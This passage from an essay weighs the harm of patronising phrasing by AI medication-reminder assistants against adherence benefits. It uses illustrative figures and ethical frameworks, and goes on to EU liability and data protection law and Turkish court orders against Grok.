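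The company should also separate the benefits of a reminder from the benefits of its style. Earlier research that Alberts and colleagues cite found that people can find humanlike interfaces more engaging and trust them more, so a friendly phrase may do some good. But if Joan would have taken her lithium after hearing "It's time for your tablet", the company can't count that dose as a benefit of saying "Good girl!"

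### Sixty slights a day

Suppose a service sends 1,000 people three medication reminders each a day, and 2% of the reminders feel demeaning to the recipient. That makes 60 slights a day, or an average of 1.8 per person in a 30-day month.

The average is misleading if some people are slighted much more than others. Suppose 50 people receive half of the slights, or 30 a day. Each of them is then slighted 18 times a month, and one in five of their reminders is demeaning. The other 950 people are each slighted about once a month.

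One slight a month is probably soon forgotten. Eighteen a month could gradually make someone doubt that they can manage their own medicine, particularly if a receptionist and a nephew talk to them in the same way. If slights build up like this, 18 slights to one person do more damage than one slight to each of 18 people. A company that records only the daily total couldn't tell these two cases apart.

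Suppose these people would take 80% of their doses without reminders and 90% with them. Each reminder is for one dose, so the service raises the number of doses taken from 2,400 to 2,700 a day.

The 300 extra doses may not go to the people who bear the slights. If the 50 have excellent memories and use the service only because a relative signed them up, they put up with half of the slights and gain almost nothing, so the company should make it easy for them to leave. If they have failing memories, they may gain more than anyone, and the company should worry that they will switch the reminders off. Even if they benefit only as much as the average customer, switching off all their reminders would mean another 15 missed doses a day.

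### Rewording, fewer reminders and user control

The company has three obvious options, whose effects depend on some further invented figures:

- It could reword the reminders. Suppose three quarters of the slights come from phrases like "Good girl!" and disappear if the assistant uses a plain sentence. The rest occur because the reminder comes at a bad moment or because someone hates being reminded at all. People take as many doses as before.
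- It could send one reminder a day instead of three. People still take 90% of the doses they are reminded about, but only 80% of the others.
- It could let users choose the wording and timing, or turn reminders off. Suppose 40 of the 50 people who are slighted most do this. Thirty find settings that suit them and ten turn the reminders off, so none of the 40 is slighted any more. Nobody else touches the settings.

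| Option | Slights a day | Doses taken a day | Slights a month for each of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 2,700 | 18 |
| Rewording | 15 | 2,700 | 4 or 5 |
| One reminder a day | 20 | 2,500 | 6 |
| User control | 36 | 2,697 | None for 40 people, 18 for the other ten |
| Rewording and user control | 9 | 2,697 | None for 40 people, 4 or 5 for the other ten |

Rewording is better than sending fewer reminders because it prevents more slights and causes no missed doses. The order in which the company considers its options also matters. With the original wording, cutting the reminders to one a day prevents 40 slights but causes 200 missed doses, or five for each slight prevented. After rewording, the same cut would prevent only ten more slights and still cause 200 missed doses, or twenty for each slight prevented. A company that skipped the fourth step could therefore conclude that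 it had to send fewer reminders when it only had to remove "Good girl!" from them.

User control greatly helps the 40 people who use it. It doesn't help the ten who don't, who may never find the settings, or the other 950, who are still slighted about once a month. It works best when added to rewording. The ten people who turned their reminders off account for the three lost doses, and it's debatable whether the company should count a dose as a loss if the person chose to do without the reminder.

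The rate of slights is hard to measure and could easily be 1% or 4%, but this would halve or double every figure for slights without changing their ranking. The comparison is more sensitive to the assumption that people would take as many doses with plain wording. If they took 88% of their doses instead of 90%, they would take 60 fewer doses a day. The assumption should be checked because people in the small study of exercise chatbots walked more with the warmer versions. Plain wording could also increase the number of doses taken, since Alberts and colleagues argue that people keep up a habit more willingly if they feel capable and in charge. The company could settle the question by giving each version to a random half of its customers.

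### What if the baby talk works?

Suppose the company runs this test and finds that people take 30 fewer doses a day with the plain wording. Rewording still prevents 45 slights a day, but the company now has to decide whether the extra doses justify the baby talk. Three common views of how to weigh benefits and harms give different answers.

**Adding up wellbeing.** Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's wellbeing. To apply this view, the company needs to express slights and doses in the same unit. Suppose one in 3,000 extra doses prevents a week-long hospital stay. Every 100 days, the baby talk then prevents one such stay and causes 4,500 slights. If each slight causes ten minutes of irritation, that is 750 hours of irritation, compared with 168 hours in hospital. The baby talk does more good than harm if an hour of the hospital stay is more than about four and a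 half times as bad as an hour of irritation, which may well be true for someone seriously ill.

To calculate the sum, the company has to state its assumptions, and anyone who disagrees can change them. For example, someone who thinks the slights build up can give the later ones more weight. But the figure of ten minutes is little better than a guess, and the answer depends on it. Adding the slights together may also seem wrong, because nobody experiences 750 hours of irritation, and with enough customers, the same method could let brief annoyances outweigh somebody's death.

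The gains and losses also fall on different people. Over those 100 days, each of the 50 people suffers about 45 slights that plain wording would have prevented. If Joan is one of the 50, the person who stays out of hospital may be someone else, and telling her that the overall benefit outweighs her humiliation isn't much of an answer.

**Respect as a limit.** On this view, no ordinary benefit can justify certain ways of treating people, such as talking to competent adults as if they were toddlers. The company should drop the baby talk, accept the loss of 30 doses, and look for a respectful way to get them back, such as better timing. The view explains why Joan has a complaint even if the service does more good than harm and helps her too.

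It is hard to say where the limit lies. After rewording, 15 reminders a day still feel demeaning to somebody. If the limit ruled out everything that anyone found demeaning, the company would have to close the service, which would hardly show respect for the other customers. So the limit has to apply to what the company does, such as choosing a babyish script or ignoring requests to stop using it, and not to every hurt feeling that results. An absolute limit is also hard to defend when the stakes are high. If "Good girl!" were the only thing that could get a confused woman out of a burning kitchen, hardly anybody would object to it. But anyone who allows that exception has to decide how large a benefit is enough, which again means weighing the harm against the benefit.

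Alberts and colleagues suggest that respect can help designers "structure and prioritise conflicting values", but their account doesn't clearly support a firm limit. They base their duties on the effects of disrespect, so it's unclear why a large enough benefit to someone's health couldn't outweigh a small affront to their competence. A firm limit seems to need a foundation closer to Kant's.

**Letting informed users choose.** The company could tell customers that the chatty version seems to help some people remember but that others find it patronising, and let them choose. Joan would choose the plain sentence, and a neighbour who enjoys being called sweetheart could keep the chatty version. This approach avoids having to assign a value to anyone's feelings, and it suits matters of taste such as tone.

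To help with this, Alberts and colleagues suggest that a system could show users what it has inferred about them in ordinary language, so that they can correct it. Menus and buttons can also be better than conversation for some purposes, because people can see their options and don't have to refuse something that seems to have feelings. A customer who dislikes being called "sweetheart" can turn it off with a switch more comfortably than by telling a cheerful voice to stop.

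But if most people never open the settings, the company chooses for them when it picks the default. Alberts and colleagues recommend a default that is professional, polite, accessible and clear. Customers also can't easily foresee how they will feel after hearing "Good girl!" a hundred times, so the company should ask them again after a month or two. Consent doesn't remove every harm. Someone may agree to an app that monitors whether they take their tablets and still feel watched and controlled by it.

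Some people can't make the choice because they have forgotten what the reminders are for. Others make a choice that affects somebody else. If Joan turns off her reminders and relapses, her daughter may have to take weeks off work to look after her. The daughter therefore has a good reason to argue with Joan, but not to overrule her while she is well enough to decide.

If people take at least as many tablets with the plain wording, all three views recommend it, and the company needn't decide which view is right. If the baby talk gets people to take more tablets, the most defensible policy is probably to make the plain version the default and openly offer the other. That way the company doesn't choose to demean anyone, and people helped by the baby talk can still have it. Adding up harms and benefits is more useful for deciding how many reminders to send, because those options differ in convenience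 and health but none is insulting.

### When a safeguard protects a few and annoys many

Suppose the assistant asks for confirmation whenever someone tries to record the same tablet twice in a day, which happens 50 times a day across the 1,000 customers. Nearly all of these people have pressed the button twice by mistake or are recording yesterday's tablet late. But one check in 500 prevents a dangerous double dose, or one every ten days.

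Adding up the harms and benefits strongly favours the check. If each of the 499 unnecessary checks causes ten seconds of irritation, the total is less than an hour and a half, which is tiny compared with the benefit of preventing a poisoning. But this sum omits the way repeated needless warnings can make the check less effective. People who see many of them may start to dismiss them unread, including the person who is about to take too much lithium.

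The company can reduce this problem by showing the check only for medicines that are dangerous in a double dose. If those account for a fifth of the checks, there will be 99 unnecessary checks for each poisoning prevented instead of 499, and the company will prevent just as many poisonings. It could also show the check only to customers over 75. That might reduce the number of checks further, but it would single people out on the assumption that old people are muddled, and it would miss a confused 60-year-old. Someone who treats respect as a limit has reason to prefer the rule about medicines, even if the rule about age causes fewer interruptions.

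The wording of a prompt also matters. "You recorded this tablet at 8.05. Record another?" protects a capable adult as well as "Are you sure you're not getting muddled?" does, and it gives them a fact they would want without insulting them.

Informed choice works least well in this case, because a person who is confused enough to take a second dose may also be confused enough to turn off the check. Customers could decide while they are still well, much as the woman with memory problems proposed to put instructions for her bot in her legal papers. For a drug like lithium, the company could reasonably keep the check on but let people shorten it.

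None of this justifies a safeguard that probably doesn't work, such as GPT-5.2's soothing phrases.

### What the law counts as harm

Courts don't usually compare slights with doses. The law instead sets conditions for when someone can claim compensation, and most slights don't meet them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage even if they weren't at fault. It treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. Personal injury includes damage to psychological health, but only if the damage is "medically recognised and medically certified", affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment.

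Under these rules, a customer who feels humiliated 18 times a month has no claim. A customer who develops depression might have one if a doctor certifies the diagnosis. They would still have to link the illness to a defect in the assistant, and the company could point to other problems in their life that year.

It's also uncertain whether a demeaning sentence is a defect. Under the directive, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book. A court would have to decide whether "Good girl!" is more like a line in a book or a fault in a machine. Discrimination doesn't trigger liability by itself either, so if an assistant patronises a user because of their dialect, the user would also need to show an injury. People can still bring claims under other laws.

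The EU's product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent causes them to lose.

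The European Commission proposed a second law, an AI liability directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving it. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. The examples in the debate were exploding phone chargers and cyberattacks, so even a revived directive might do little for people belittled by a chatbot.

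### Hurt feelings and personal data

European data protection law gives hurt feelings much more weight. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man who had applied for a job at a German bank. An employee meant to tell him that the bank couldn't meet his salary expectations, but mistakenly sent the message to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The man said he was humiliated that someone in his field knew he had failed in a pay negotiation, and he feared that the information would spread.

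The first German court awarded him €1,000. An appeal court overturned the award, holding that such humiliation wasn't damage. Germany's highest civil court then asked whether annoyance, worry and similar feelings could count as damage, given that they are part of everyday life.

The Court of Justice answered that these feelings can count as damage, and that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. But the person must prove the feelings, their negative consequences, and that a breach of data protection law caused them. A national court may award a very small sum if the damage is small, and in some cases an apology may be enough. The size of the award must not depend on how badly the company behaved, because the award is meant to compensate, not to punish.

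The court has since made it harder to profit from such claims. *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) concerned a man who signed up for an optician's newsletter, soon asked for a copy of his data, and demanded compensation when the company refused. The company said he did this to many businesses. The court confirmed that uncertainty about what has happened to one's data can count as damage, but a claimant gets no compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage, as when they handed over the data in order to create a claim.

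Under these rulings, if the assistant announces to Joan's visitors that she takes lithium, and this breaches data protection law, she could claim for her embarrassment, however mild. If it calls her a good girl when she is alone, she may be just as embarrassed, but she has no such claim unless the company also misused her data. European law therefore compensates a small hurt caused by an informational harm, but usually not the same hurt caused by a slight.

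This difference is defensible. A court can establish whether a bank sent a message to the wrong person, but it would struggle to decide whether "sweetheart" was condescending. If every unwelcome endearment could lead to a lawsuit, companies might respond with disclaimers and stiff, defensive replies, which many users also find insulting.

### Turkey and Grok

Some laws punish insults directly. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked posts by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said that Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the order covered 50 posts and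 cited national security and public order. X removed some of the posts and blocked others in Turkey. Grok posted the replies after a change to its filters that was later reversed.

The order had little to do with how Grok treated its users. Grok was answering their questions, and its insults were aimed at a president, a dead statesman and a religion. The order would not have helped a user whom Grok had called an idiot. It also came from a legal system that regularly restricts criticism. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) mentions that an investigative journalist was fined the same month for posts that a court found insulting to the president.

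Other Turkish orders against Grok went beyond insults. In September 2025, a court ordered Grok's entire X account blocked, though nobody had enforced the order by August 2026. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026 in which courts blocked posts about alleged favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas. Those posts may have embarrassed officials, but citizens have good reason to ask about such matters.

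The Turkish cases show the risk of using the law to prevent offence in general. Officials can get a court order more easily than a retired teacher can, so a broad ban on offensive output may mostly protect people who already have power. A rule that requires claimants to prove damage to themselves, as the European ones do, is harder to misuse this way, but it leaves Joan to rely on the company's settings and good sense.
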